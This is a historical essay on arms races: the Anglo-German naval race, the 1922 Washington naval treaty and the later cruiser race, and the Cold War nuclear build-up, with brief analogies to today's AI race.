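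British arms makers also had an interest in the scare. H. H. Mulliner was managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy naval guns and wanted government orders. He had been warning officials since 1906 that Krupp was expanding, and he gave evidence to the cabinet in early March 1909. When his role became public, critics of the arms trade presented the scare as the work of a salesman. The affair shows that a supplier with a stake in the decision could reach the people making it. But the cabinet had settled on its building plan on 24 February, before it heard him, so his evidence cannot explain that plan. His earlier warnings may still have influenced the Admiralty. Mulliner gained little, since his company soon replaced him with an admiral.

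As a compromise, Britain planned to start four ships at once and four more by April 1910 if Germany's conduct made them necessary. The Conservative press wanted all eight immediately. Jobs strengthened the case for building, because shipyards were short of work and the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, estimated that one dreadnought employed about 7,000 men for two years. The Liberals drew up a budget that raised taxes on the rich to pay for the ships without giving up old-age pensions and other social programmes. The House of Lords rejected it in November 1909, which forced a general election, and passed it in April 1910, the same month Britain began the second four ships.

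### When did informed Germans know?

Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow had doubts before the scare peaked. In December 1908 he proposed going back to three ships a year, which would have delayed some ships without cancelling any. Tirpitz called this a humiliation. On 6 May 1909, after parliament had adopted Asquith's plan, Tirpitz wrote to the chief of the Kaiser's naval office that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for better relations with Britain. He no longer spoke of building faster. In June he conceded that his proposed ratio of four British ships to three German ones was unrealistic.

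Spring 1909 is therefore the best estimate of when the people in charge knew that they could not win by building. In October 1911, Eduard von Capelle, Tirpitz's closest aide, still claimed in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (Capelle, 1911) that Britain was less able than Germany to cope with an arms race and would eventually have to seek an agreement. The naval office was then pressing for another amendment, so his claim is better evidence of what he wanted others to believe than of his own view.

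Germany had some reason to keep building for a few more months. Sondhaus argues that any of several domestic problems could have disrupted the British programme, and the fight over the budget nearly did. Hope of such a disruption became much weaker in April 1910, when Britain had the money and the ships were under way.

### The bargain behind the fleet

The historian Eckart Kehr gave the classic domestic explanation in *Battleship Building and Party Politics in Germany* (1930). Heavy industry wanted steady orders for steel, armour and guns. The great landowners of eastern Germany cared little about the fleet but wanted higher tariffs on imported grain. According to Kehr, the landowners supported the Navy Laws, which gave industry its orders, and industry supported the higher tariff passed in 1902. Both groups also feared the Social Democrats, the growing workers' party, and hoped that a popular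 fleet would draw support away from the party. Epkenhans (2004), in *Schlachtflottenbau und Werftindustrie 1897-1914*, likewise describes a hope that successful power politics and general prosperity would soften the social disruption of rapid industrial growth.

The political scientist Jack Snyder generalised this argument in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He called such bargains logrolling, in which groups support one another's favoured policies until the state adopts more than any of them wanted. Suppose, for example, that three groups each want a project that is worth 10 to them and nothing to the others. Each project costs 12, so none is worth building, but the three groups split the cost of any project equally. If two groups vote for each other's projects, each gains 10 and pays 8, while the third pays 8 and gains nothing. If the third group then gets its project as well, every group gains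 10 and pays 12, and all three are worse off than if they had built nothing.

In Snyder's account, the fleet antagonised Britain, the grain tariff antagonised Russia, and the army's plans for a rapid offensive threatened Germany's neighbours. Each policy had its own supporters, but few Germans would have chosen to make all these enemies at once. A bargain among such groups is also hard to leave. Tirpitz warned that the parties behind the navy might react unpredictably if the government abandoned the race, and that Germany had already invested too much to stop.

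### Objections to the domestic explanation

Kehr's study ends in 1901, so it better explains how the programme began than why it continued after 1909. By then the bargain behind the fleet was breaking down over who should pay. In June 1909 Bülow asked the Reichstag for a tax reform that included an inheritance tax. The Conservatives, who represented the landowners, helped to defeat it, and he resigned the next month. The landowners had accepted the fleet as part of the bargain, but their refusal to pay for it made the race harder to continue.

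Support for the navy also extended well beyond industry and the landowners. Tirpitz recalled that in 1907 the centrist parties and the Liberals competed to champion an amendment. In the 1970s the historian Geoff Eley disputed the link between Kehr's alliance and the Navy Law of 1898, and stressed that radical nationalists were a force in their own right. The Navy League, a mass organisation that campaigned for a bigger fleet, sometimes demanded more than the government wanted. By Tirpitz's account, its campaign influenced the Kaiser so much in 1905–06 that Tirpitz offered to resign rather than ask for a larger increase. Tirpitz wrote this after Germany had lost the war and had reason to make himself look moderate, but his account fits Eley's view that the League was more than a government tool.

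Krupp profited from the build-up, but *Krupp and the Imperial German Navy, 1898-1914* (Epkenhans, 2000) attributes the shape of the race to politics and military officials. A company's profits from an arms race don't show that it controls the race, and this applies equally to the companies that gain from today's AI race.

Other historians put more weight on foreign affairs. Germans had some reason to fear Britain. In February 1905 a British naval official, Arthur Lee, boasted that the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read of a declaration of war in the papers. Tirpitz also timed his laws to follow foreign crises, such as the British seizure of German mail steamers in 1900. Fear of Britain helps to explain why the Reichstag voted for ships, but it explains less well why Germany kept building them, because the two chancellors of the period, who had to consider German security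 as a whole, both wanted to slow down. Glaser's judgement that the German naval build-up was suboptimal supports the same conclusion.

### A fixed schedule and a veto

The way Germany made decisions probably explains the years after 1909 better than Kehr's bargain does. Britain voted money for battleships one year at a time, so its programme could fall to two ships and rise to eight within a year. The German Navy Law fixed the number of ships and when each had to be replaced. Tirpitz wanted what he called an Iron Budget, under which ships would always be replaced and no Reichstag could legally shrink the fleet by withholding funds. Building would then continue unless someone changed the law. When the German ambassador in London suggested returning to a service life of 25 years to calm the British, Tirpitz refused because that would have left a gap in the building schedule after 1917.

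Changing the law meant overruling Tirpitz, and only the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, could do that. He loved the fleet and had tied his prestige to it. In August 1908 he told a British envoy that he would not limit the programme, and in 1910 Tirpitz convinced him that concessions would end in a "fiasco". The chief of the Kaiser's naval office treated keeping the 1908 law as a matter of national honour. *Decay* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes Tirpitz as haunted until the war by the fear that his life's work might prove a failure. He was the person best placed to tell the Kaiser that the plan had failed, but he also had the most to lose from saying so.

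### The Haldane mission and the naval holiday

Tirpitz's veto also affected talks with Britain. In January 1909 he offered to build three ships a year for ten years if Britain built no more than four. This would have given Germany three more ships by 1918 than its own law provided. In September he accepted a ratio of three to two, but counted ships paid for by British dominions such as Australia, a condition he could expect Britain to reject. In November he dropped that condition. By then the two sides' ratios were close, because the British Admiralty had settled on a lead of 60%. If Britain had 30 ships, Tirpitz's ratio would have allowed Germany 20 and the Admiralty's about 19.

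The larger obstacle was that the new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise in return that it would stay neutral if another power attacked Germany. The British thought this would wreck their understandings with France and Russia, and Grey wanted a naval agreement with no political conditions. Sondhaus concludes that the race would probably have ended if the two sides had disagreed only about ship numbers.

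The best-known attempt at a settlement failed over the same disagreement. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir during a dispute with France, and backed down after a British warning. Tirpitz used the humiliation to demand another amendment, which would keep three squadrons in constant service instead of two and add three battleships. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Bethmann again wanted a promise of neutrality, and Britain saw little reason to make concessions for a superiority it already had. Tirpitz wrote that the talks helped to reduce his request from three ships to two, but the law as passed still raised the planned number of battleships from 38 to 41. According to 1914-1918-online, such talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage.

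Winston Churchill, who had taken over the British navy ministry, made a simpler proposal in March 1912 and repeated it in 1913. Both countries would take a "naval holiday", a year in which neither started building a capital ship. If Germany gave up the three ships it might start in 1913, Britain would give up five. The Kaiser answered that only allies could make such arrangements. A holiday would have frozen Britain's lead, broken the schedule in the Navy Law and left shipyards without new orders, while other navies continued to build. The main naval powers agreed to a building holiday in a 1922 treaty, after the First World War had removed the German fleet.

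Historians disagree about whether Churchill was sincere in proposing a naval holiday. 1914-1918-online treats talk of naval holidays as propaganda, while Maurer (2014) calls it a persistent attempt to halt the competition. Maurer also thinks Germany would have served its own interests better by cooperating, and this seems right even if Churchill was bluffing. Accepting would have meant delaying ships Germany was struggling to afford, and a British refusal would then have exposed the bluff.

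### How money and the army slowed the fleet

German building slowed anyway. The 1908 law was to cut it from four ships a year to two in 1912, but Tirpitz had never meant to let that happen. He would have needed six extra ships to keep building three a year until 1917, but the 1912 amendment gave him at most three. According to Seligmann and Epkenhans, Capelle warned almost immediately after the amendment that there would be no money for further increases, and that Germany would struggle to match any advance in speed or guns. Ships were also becoming hard to crew, and officers in the fleet complained that they needed more men, better pay and more training rather than more ships.

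The army was also asking for money. Bülow had already concluded that Germany could not afford both a strong army and a strong navy, and that only the army could defend it on the continent. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) finds that the army's expansion in 1912 came largely at the navy's expense. The article attributes this to the generals, who thought only about land war, had no place for the fleet in their plans and regarded it as a drain on men and money. British historians have usually taken it instead as a sign that the Germans knew they could not win at sea.

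Both explanations may be true of different people. Either way, Germany slowed its naval build-up without a treaty and without Tirpitz publicly admitting defeat, because the money went to the army instead. This did not make Germany's neighbours safer. The larger army alarmed France and Russia, which expanded their own forces, so the end of the naval race helped speed up the arms race on land.

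## How did the naval powers scrap their battleship programmes in 1922?

The Anglo-German naval race faded when Germany shifted spending to its army. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another race, which they ended by treaty in February 1922. They agreed to stop building battleships and battlecruisers, scrap dozens of existing ones, and start almost no new ones until late 1931.

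### Why all three governments wanted to stop

In August 1916 the US Congress approved a building programme, including ten battleships and six battlecruisers, meant to make the American navy as strong as any in the world. President Woodrow Wilson expected such a fleet to give him leverage over Britain, as Maurer explains in Goldstein and Maurer's essay collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Construction continued after the war, and in December 1920 the president-elect, Warren Harding, was still calling for "a big navy and a big merchant marine".

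Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, traces the plan to 1907, when the Japanese navy named the United States as its hypothetical enemy. At first the choice of enemy was little more than a pretext for asking for money. By 1918, after quarrels over Japanese expansion in China and Siberia, a growing number of officers believed that the United States was a threat.

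Britain first tried to slow the race on its own. At the end of the war it stopped building capital ships and cancelled three sisters of the battlecruiser *Hood*. Edward Grey, by then ambassador in Washington, expected the Americans to follow Britain's example. But the Americans, like Germany after 1905, had already committed themselves to a large programme, and they kept building. In the winter of 1920–21 the British government reluctantly decided to compete.

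Competing would have been very expensive. Admiral John Jellicoe estimated in 1919 that Britain needed 16 capital ships in the Pacific to match Japan, at a running cost of £14 million a year. Britain already owed American lenders a huge war debt, and the prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that higher taxes or more borrowing would hold back the economy. Even the Admiralty's projections showed that the United States could stay ahead in an all-out race. Japan was in a recession. Its navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had drawn up the eight-eight plan himself, but in February 1919 he told a parliamentary committee that Japan was not up to competing with the Americans.

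The United States could have afforded its programme. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, thinks the country could have added $100 million or more a year to the roughly $350 million it spent on its navy in the 1920s. But voters wanted naval spending cut, and the Harding administration believed Congress would never pay for the full programme.

New designs were also overtaking ships that had just entered service. The newest American battleship, the *Maryland*, displaced 32,600 tons, while Japan was planning four battleships of about 47,000 tons each, with 18-inch guns.

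### Hughes names the ships

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921, with France and Italy also taking part. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the other delegations by reading out a list of ships to scrap. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he argued that each programme led to another, so governments could not regulate the competition and had to end it at once. He added that no country should have to make the sacrifice alone.

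Hughes proposed that the powers abandon all their capital-ship programmes, scrap many older ships, and build no capital ships for at least ten years. Each navy's existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships, would determine its share.

| Hughes's offer | New ships to give up | Tonnage when complete | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage | Ships to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 18 |
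| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 10 |

These figures add up to 1,878,043 tons, the total the Associated Press reported in The Tampa Times. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships rather than 70, apparently because it left out the four ships Britain had not started. Japan would also give up eight ships it had planned but not begun.

The total overstates the sacrifice. Older ships, many from before the *Dreadnought*, made up 43% of the tonnage, and Britain had already scrapped some of those on its list. The Americans gave up the most of real value. They had spent over $330 million on their 15 new ships, some of which were 60% to 80% complete.

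Hughes's surprise offer also weakened the people most likely to object to it. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, Ernest May writes that the offer was instantly popular and left the admirals at the conference powerless. He links the slower progress of later conferences partly to officers having more say in them. Unlike the admirals in Washington, Tirpitz had been able to block concessions throughout Germany's talks with Britain.

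Hughes also refused to make either arms limits or a settlement of political disputes in Asia wait for the other, so the delegates discussed both at once. Britain's alliance with Japan worried the Americans, and the delegates replaced it with a wider agreement. They also signed a separate treaty on China. The Anglo-German talks had broken down over a political question of this kind.

### The ratio, the bases and the *Mutsu*

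Hughes's plan allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage, but the Japanese navy wanted 70%. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender, the same two-thirds rule that Tirpitz had relied on. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's if Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, and 67% stronger if Japan had 60%. Japanese officers therefore believed that the ten points would decide whether they won or lost a war.

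Kato Tomosaburo led the Japanese delegation because his prime minister thought no civilian could restrain the navy. According to Asada, Kato decided almost at once to accept 60%, because he thought avoiding war with the United States mattered more than the exact ratio. He also cared more about American bases in the western Pacific than about the ratio, since the American fleet would find it hard to fight near Japan without them. The agreement on bases began with a private conversation on 1 December between Kato and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, according to minutes quoted by the State Department. The three powers promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.

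The quarrel over the ratio was genuine, even though Kato put the bases first. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation), went behind his back and telegraphed his own objections to Tokyo. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, witnesses saw the vice-admiral in tears, shouting that for him "war with America starts now". An American critic nonetheless complained in *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), reprinted by Teaching American History, that the quarrel was "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective.

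Japan also asked to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list of ships to scrap. The Americans agreed in mid-December, and Japan scrapped the older *Settsu* instead. The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported that Britain would get new ships in return. Because Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two battleships that it had offered to destroy, and Britain received permission to build two new ones. The two countries had to scrap six older ships in exchange for these four.

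The Americans had an advantage in this bargaining because Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. According to the U.S. Army, nearly 5,000 messages were deciphered or translated over a few months, and the Americans knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. *The Black Chamber* (2021), published by the bureau's modern successor, the National Security Agency, rates the telegrams as of mixed value because some translations arrived after newspapers had reported the same facts. It still concludes that they helped American negotiators hold Japan to its minimum. Since Kato had decided early to accept 60%, the telegrams probably mattered mainly because they showed Hughes that he did not need to offer more.

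### The terms

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force in August 1923. The table gives the main limits in tons, from the text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The American and British figures for ships kept include each country's two additional ships and exclude the ships these replaced.

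| | Capital ships kept | Their tonnage | Long-term limit | Limit for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The long-term limits set capital-ship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements, no country could start building one before 12 November 1931. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.

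The rules for scrapping made it hard to return a ship to service. Within six months of the treaty coming into force, the owner had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, fire controls and radio, along with either the armour or the engines. Within 18 months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. It could not sell the ship to another navy, and shipyards in the five countries could not build warships above the treaty's size limits for anyone else.

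The powers promised to tell one another the dates and dimensions of any replacement ship, but the treaty gave them no right of inspection. This mattered less than it would for most weapons, because a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard and was hard to hide. Hughes had not tried to limit aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial ones, and AI presents a similar difficulty.

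### What happened to the ships and the shipyards

The United States was building 15 ships. It completed two, converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* into aircraft carriers, and destroyed the other 11, including the battleship *Washington*, which the navy had already launched and sank off Virginia in 1924. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* into carriers. The treaty allowed these conversions as a way to save money, and they gave both navies large carriers much sooner than they might otherwise have had. The two Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

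The treaty made no provision for shipyards or their workers, and its limits on foreign sales closed off one possible source of orders. Clinton Bardo, president of the New York Shipbuilding Company, later said that in 1927 there was serious doubt whether his firm could go on building ships. Time's *Army & Navy* printed his statement during a Senate inquiry, at which he had reason to plead hardship, and he did not say how much of the trouble came from the treaty. Shipbuilders looked for other government support. The Australian Press Association reported Bardo's testimony that they had spent $143,000 to help pass a 1928 law favouring American merchant shipping.

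Japan also made deep cuts in naval personnel, and in 1922 its naval academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many cadets as the year before. Asada thinks these cuts hurt morale more than the loss of the ships did. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination of Japan's prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes that the cuts had affected most.

### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships as well. His offer allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each, and Japan 270,000 tons, of cruisers and destroyers combined, with separate limits for submarines. The final treaty dropped these totals. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked.

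Navies soon competed in the types of ship that the treaty did not limit. The Japanese planned to use large, fast submarines to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, so that the two sides would be closer to equal when they met. The prospect of further limits also gave them a reason to build faster, and they rushed to complete new cruisers, destroyers and submarines before a second conference could stop them.

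The second conference met at Geneva in the summer of 1927, but France and Italy did not attend. Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships but wanted more cruisers to defend its empire. The two governments could not agree on the types or total tonnage of cruisers, and the conference failed.

In 1929 the public learned that American shipbuilders had sent William Shearer, a self-described naval expert, to the 1927 Geneva naval conference. Shearer sued three companies that year for $257,655 in unpaid fees, and said that they had already paid him $51,230. In a letter published with Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), Bethlehem Steel admitted sharing the cost of a $25,000 fee for his work at the conference, but insisted that the companies had hired him only as an observer. Senator William Borah asked whether their directors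 were living in "an intellectual cave".

Shearer spent six weeks at Geneva giving reporters statistics that favoured a larger American fleet. Wythe Williams of the *New York Times* recalled that few correspondents felt they could ignore the figures, and that even the British had to admit they were correct. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, also vouched for them. Their accuracy made Shearer more effective than a liar would have been, because accurate figures can still mislead when a company with a stake in the outcome pays someone to select them. He then used much of the same material to lobby Congress for 15 new cruisers.

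Shearer probably did not cause the failure. Time reported that he took credit for it, but he later told the Senate that he did not claim to have broken up the conference. Britain and the United States would have disagreed over cruisers without him, and they settled the dispute at the London conference of 1930 only because Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, were determined to settle it. Like Mulliner in 1909, Shearer had access to influential people but did not make the decision. But the affair shows that a treaty can cancel a supplier's orders and leave the supplier with the money and the motive to oppose the next treaty.

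### Japan's navy turns against the treaty

Kato Tomosaburo had overruled his navy without persuading it. After the conference he wanted to let civilians serve as navy minister and to put the naval general staff firmly under the minister's control, but he was ill with cancer and died in August 1923 before he could do either. Meanwhile, Kato Kanji, by then deputy head of the naval general staff, and his allies had pushed through a new national defence policy that treated war with the United States as inevitable.

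Asada describes how the Japanese navy split between supporters of naval limits, mostly in the ministry, and a "fleet faction" that blamed the 1922 treaty for leaving Japan weak. Crews tried to make up for Japan's lower ratio with dangerous night exercises, and in August 1927 a double collision between four cruisers caused 120 casualties. The quarrel became public in 1930, when the Japanese prime minister overrode the naval general staff to sign the London treaty. That treaty limited the smaller warships of the three largest navies. Its text, published by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the ban on starting battleships through 1936.

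Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and the political settlement behind the naval limits collapsed. The Great Depression had weakened the Japanese politicians who promised prosperity through trade and cooperation. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty without Japan, and the competition in battleships resumed.

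The United States built less than the naval treaties allowed. Buckley finds that three administrations in a row chose to stay below the limits because they preferred to cut taxes and pay off debt. The introduction to Goldstein and Maurer's collection nevertheless blames the limits for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s.

### Did the treaty matter, or had budgets already decided?

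American thrift also supports Bruce Berkowitz's more sceptical argument, in *Calculated Risks*, that the treaty may have been "irrelevant" because voters and legislatures would have stopped the battleships anyway. Japan could not afford the race, Britain did not want to pay for it, and Congress was tired of it.

Maurer replies that the outcome looks inevitable only in hindsight. Lloyd George had sought a naval agreement with the Americans at the Paris peace conference in 1919, and Grey sought one in Washington later that year. Both attempts failed, even though money was already short. Winston Churchill then proposed building about four capital ships a year for four or five years. Maurer takes Lloyd George's absence from the Washington conference as a sign that he expected it to fail, although Lloyd George was also busy with negotiations over Ireland. The failed Geneva naval conference of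 1927 is probably Maurer's best evidence, because governments that wanted to save money still could not agree.

Tight budgets would have slowed all three programmes, but they do not easily explain why the United States destroyed ships that were well on the way to completion, since finishing them would have cost much less than starting new ones. If the Americans had finished even half of these ships, Britain and Japan would have had a strong reason to keep building despite the cost. Britain had already tried halting construction without an agreement, and the Americans had not followed.

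The budgets also made the agreement easier to reach. Hughes gave up ships that Congress might never have paid for, and in return his rivals gave up theirs. Buckley thinks the United States got a better ratio this way than it probably would have by building. The trade worked because the ships were already under construction, so Britain and Japan could not count on Congress to cancel them. The treaty therefore deserves much of the credit for stopping all three programmes at once. Berkowitz's argument is stronger for the years that followed, when the United States spent less on its navy than the treaty allowed.

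## Why did the nuclear build-up last so long, and what reversed it?

The nuclear build-up lasted about four decades, whereas the naval powers gave up their battleship programmes in 1922 after a few years of racing. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other as a functioning society, even after suffering a first strike, yet the number of warheads in the world kept rising until 1986. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the number of warheads built since 1945 at more than 125,000, with 53% built by the United States and 44% by the Soviet Union and Russia.

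| | Peak | Usable stockpile, January 2026 | Including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,255 (1967) | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | about 40,000 (1986) | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| World | about 70,300 (1986) | 9,745 | 12,187 |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the 2026 figures, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the world peak. The American peak is the Pentagon's own count. The Soviet peak is an outside estimate, 40,159 according to TIME and over 40,700 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

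The American stockpile shrank while the Soviet one was still growing. Pentagon figures reproduced in *Number of Nuclear Warheads* show the American stockpile down to 22,217 by late 1989, 29% below its peak. The Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled between 1967 and 1986. The United States was mostly retiring obsolete weapons rather than exercising restraint. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) finds that the average explosive power of American warheads fell from over a megaton to just above 200 kilotons. Over the same period, American long-range missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, so Soviet planners had little reason to feel safer.

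### Targets that multiplied

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to define how many weapons were enough. Two of his officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published the calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 30% of its people and destroy 76% of its industry. With 800 warheads, the figures would rise only to 39% and 77%. So if the threat of such losses could deter an attack at all, a few hundred warheads that were sure to arrive would be enough.

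Military planners also wanted to destroy Soviet weapons before the Soviets could fire them. That made every new missile silo, airfield and command post a target, and planners assigned several warheads to important targets in case some failed. David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) traces how this drove up the number of weapons the military said it needed in the 1950s. According to the strategist Desmond Ball, the American list of potential targets grew from about 25,000 in 1974 to some 40,000 by the early 1980s. The commander of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organisation that operated the bombers and land-based missiles, also headed the staff that chose the targets, so he had a large say in how many weapons his own command needed.

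Requirements of this kind have no natural limit if both sides use them. Suppose each side wants two warheads for every enemy missile, and each missile carries one warhead. If one side has 1,000 missiles, the other will want 2,000, and the first will then want 4,000. Unlike the rivals in Fearon's model, these two would never reach a point at which both could stop.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which would operate the American missiles built to match them, favoured high estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, favoured low ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that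 the country had fallen behind.

By September 1961 the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests about four were operational. This error was proportionally far larger than Asquith's overestimate of the German fleet in 1909.

Correcting the estimate did not end the build-up it had helped to justify. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although some White House advisers thought several hundred would be enough. David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that McNamara defended a figure close to 1,000 as the lowest he could safely take to Congress. In a 1967 speech, McNamara conceded that the American lead was larger than he had planned or the country required. He explained that officials in 1961 had needed to prepare for what the Soviet Union might build.

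By then the Soviet Union was building quickly, and it overtook the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles around 1970. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American agencies, after earlier overestimating Soviet forces, had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments during the 1960s. Inflated estimates therefore explain the American surge at the start of the decade much better than the build-up over the next 20 years.

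### Rival services and multiple warheads

In the late 1950s the US Navy argued for a small deterrent. It said its new Polaris submarines were so hard to find that they could survive any attack and then destroy Soviet cities, making a large force of bombers and land-based missiles unnecessary. The Air Force replied that the country should also be able to hit Soviet forces. The government bought 41 missile submarines, 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and hundreds of bombers.

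This resembles what Snyder called logrolling, since each service got its programme and the Navy's argument for a smaller nuclear arsenal became an argument for an additional force. But some of the duplication had a military purpose. If the Soviet Union had learned to track submarines or shoot down bombers, the United States would still have had its other weapons.

From 1970 the United States deployed missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Officials justified them as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A 1972 treaty then restricted those defences to a token level, but the MIRV programme went ahead. An accompanying agreement froze each side's number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The United States roughly doubled its long-range warheads during the 1970s, and the Soviet Union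 followed with MIRVs of its own. Both countries expanded in the category their agreement had left open, as navies had done with cruisers after 1922.

MIRVs also made land-based missiles more tempting to attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy only 500 silos. With three, it could destroy all 1,000 using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Such an attack would have been reckless, since the victim's submarines could still retaliate, but because of this vulnerability both sides had reason to fear falling behind. Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser when the deployments began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world full of MIRVs.

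### Eisenhower's warning and Kurth's production lines

President Dwight Eisenhower gave the best-known account of the suppliers' influence in his farewell address of January 1961. He warned of "unwarranted influence" by the military-industrial complex, his term for the combination of a huge permanent military and a large arms industry. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (Rosen, 1973) traces the modern idea to the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had published it five years before the address. Eisenhower also acknowledged an "imperative need" for the industry, in a passage quoted by Palley (2024). During his own presidency, the American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, partly because he saw nuclear weapons as cheaper than large conventional forces.

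In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), the political scientist James Kurth examined the few large production lines on which American companies built military aircraft and missiles. He found that as one major contract ran down, the government tended to award the same line a new one, usually for a similar product. Lockheed's missile division moved from Polaris to Poseidon and then Trident, and Boeing moved from one version of Minuteman to the next. Kurth called this pattern the follow-on imperative. Officials wanted to keep skilled teams together in case of war, companies wanted the work, and politicians wanted to avoid layoffs. Poseidon and Minuteman III were also the first American missiles with MIRVs, so the follow-on imperative may help explain why MIRVs outlived their official justification.

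The pattern has other possible explanations. A company that has just built a submarine missile is often the best qualified to build the next one, and a military that relies on such missiles will eventually need replacements. Some companies also failed when Kurth's theory would predict a rescue. Curtiss-Wright, a giant aircraft maker during the Second World War, badly needed contracts after the war but lost its place as a leading military supplier (Gholz 2000).

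Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman, fits half of Kurth's argument. According to Kristensen and Korda, the American government dismissed apparently viable and potentially much cheaper alternatives before approving it, and Sentinel is now at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost. But the work did not go to the old production line, because Boeing, the maker of Minuteman, withdrew from the competition and the contract went to Northrop Grumman.

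Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Military-Industrial Complex?* calls the complex a myth and describes relations between the Pentagon and its suppliers as increasingly adversarial. The magazine represents supporters of the Air Force, so it is hardly neutral. Suppliers can also quarrel with the Pentagon over prices while both want a bigger budget.

### Do defence jobs decide votes?

Several studies of congressional votes on nuclear weapons found that local economic benefits had at most a weak effect. If local jobs kept the build-up going, members whose districts gained the most should have voted for weapons more often than their general politics would predict. Richard Fleisher (1985) concluded that ideology explained senators' votes on the B-1 bomber better than economic benefit did. James Lindsay (1990) reached a similar conclusion for votes on a range of strategic weapons.

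Other work finds more influence. Kenneth Mayer found in the early 1990s that the Pentagon tended to award contracts faster before elections, although he doubted that it could buy votes with them. In *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe found that members were more likely to support military spending if their districts had few other industries. Her result suggests that how much a district depends on military spending matters more than the size of its contracts, since a small town may not recover from losing a factory as a large city can.

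These tests are hard to interpret. Hawkish districts may attract military industry, and members who already favour weapons may seek seats on the committees that fund them. Either would produce a correlation between jobs and votes even if jobs changed nobody's vote. Contractors can also hide a real effect by spreading the work widely. Rockwell, which built the B-1, had suppliers in 48 states. If almost every member has some jobs to protect, comparing members reveals little.

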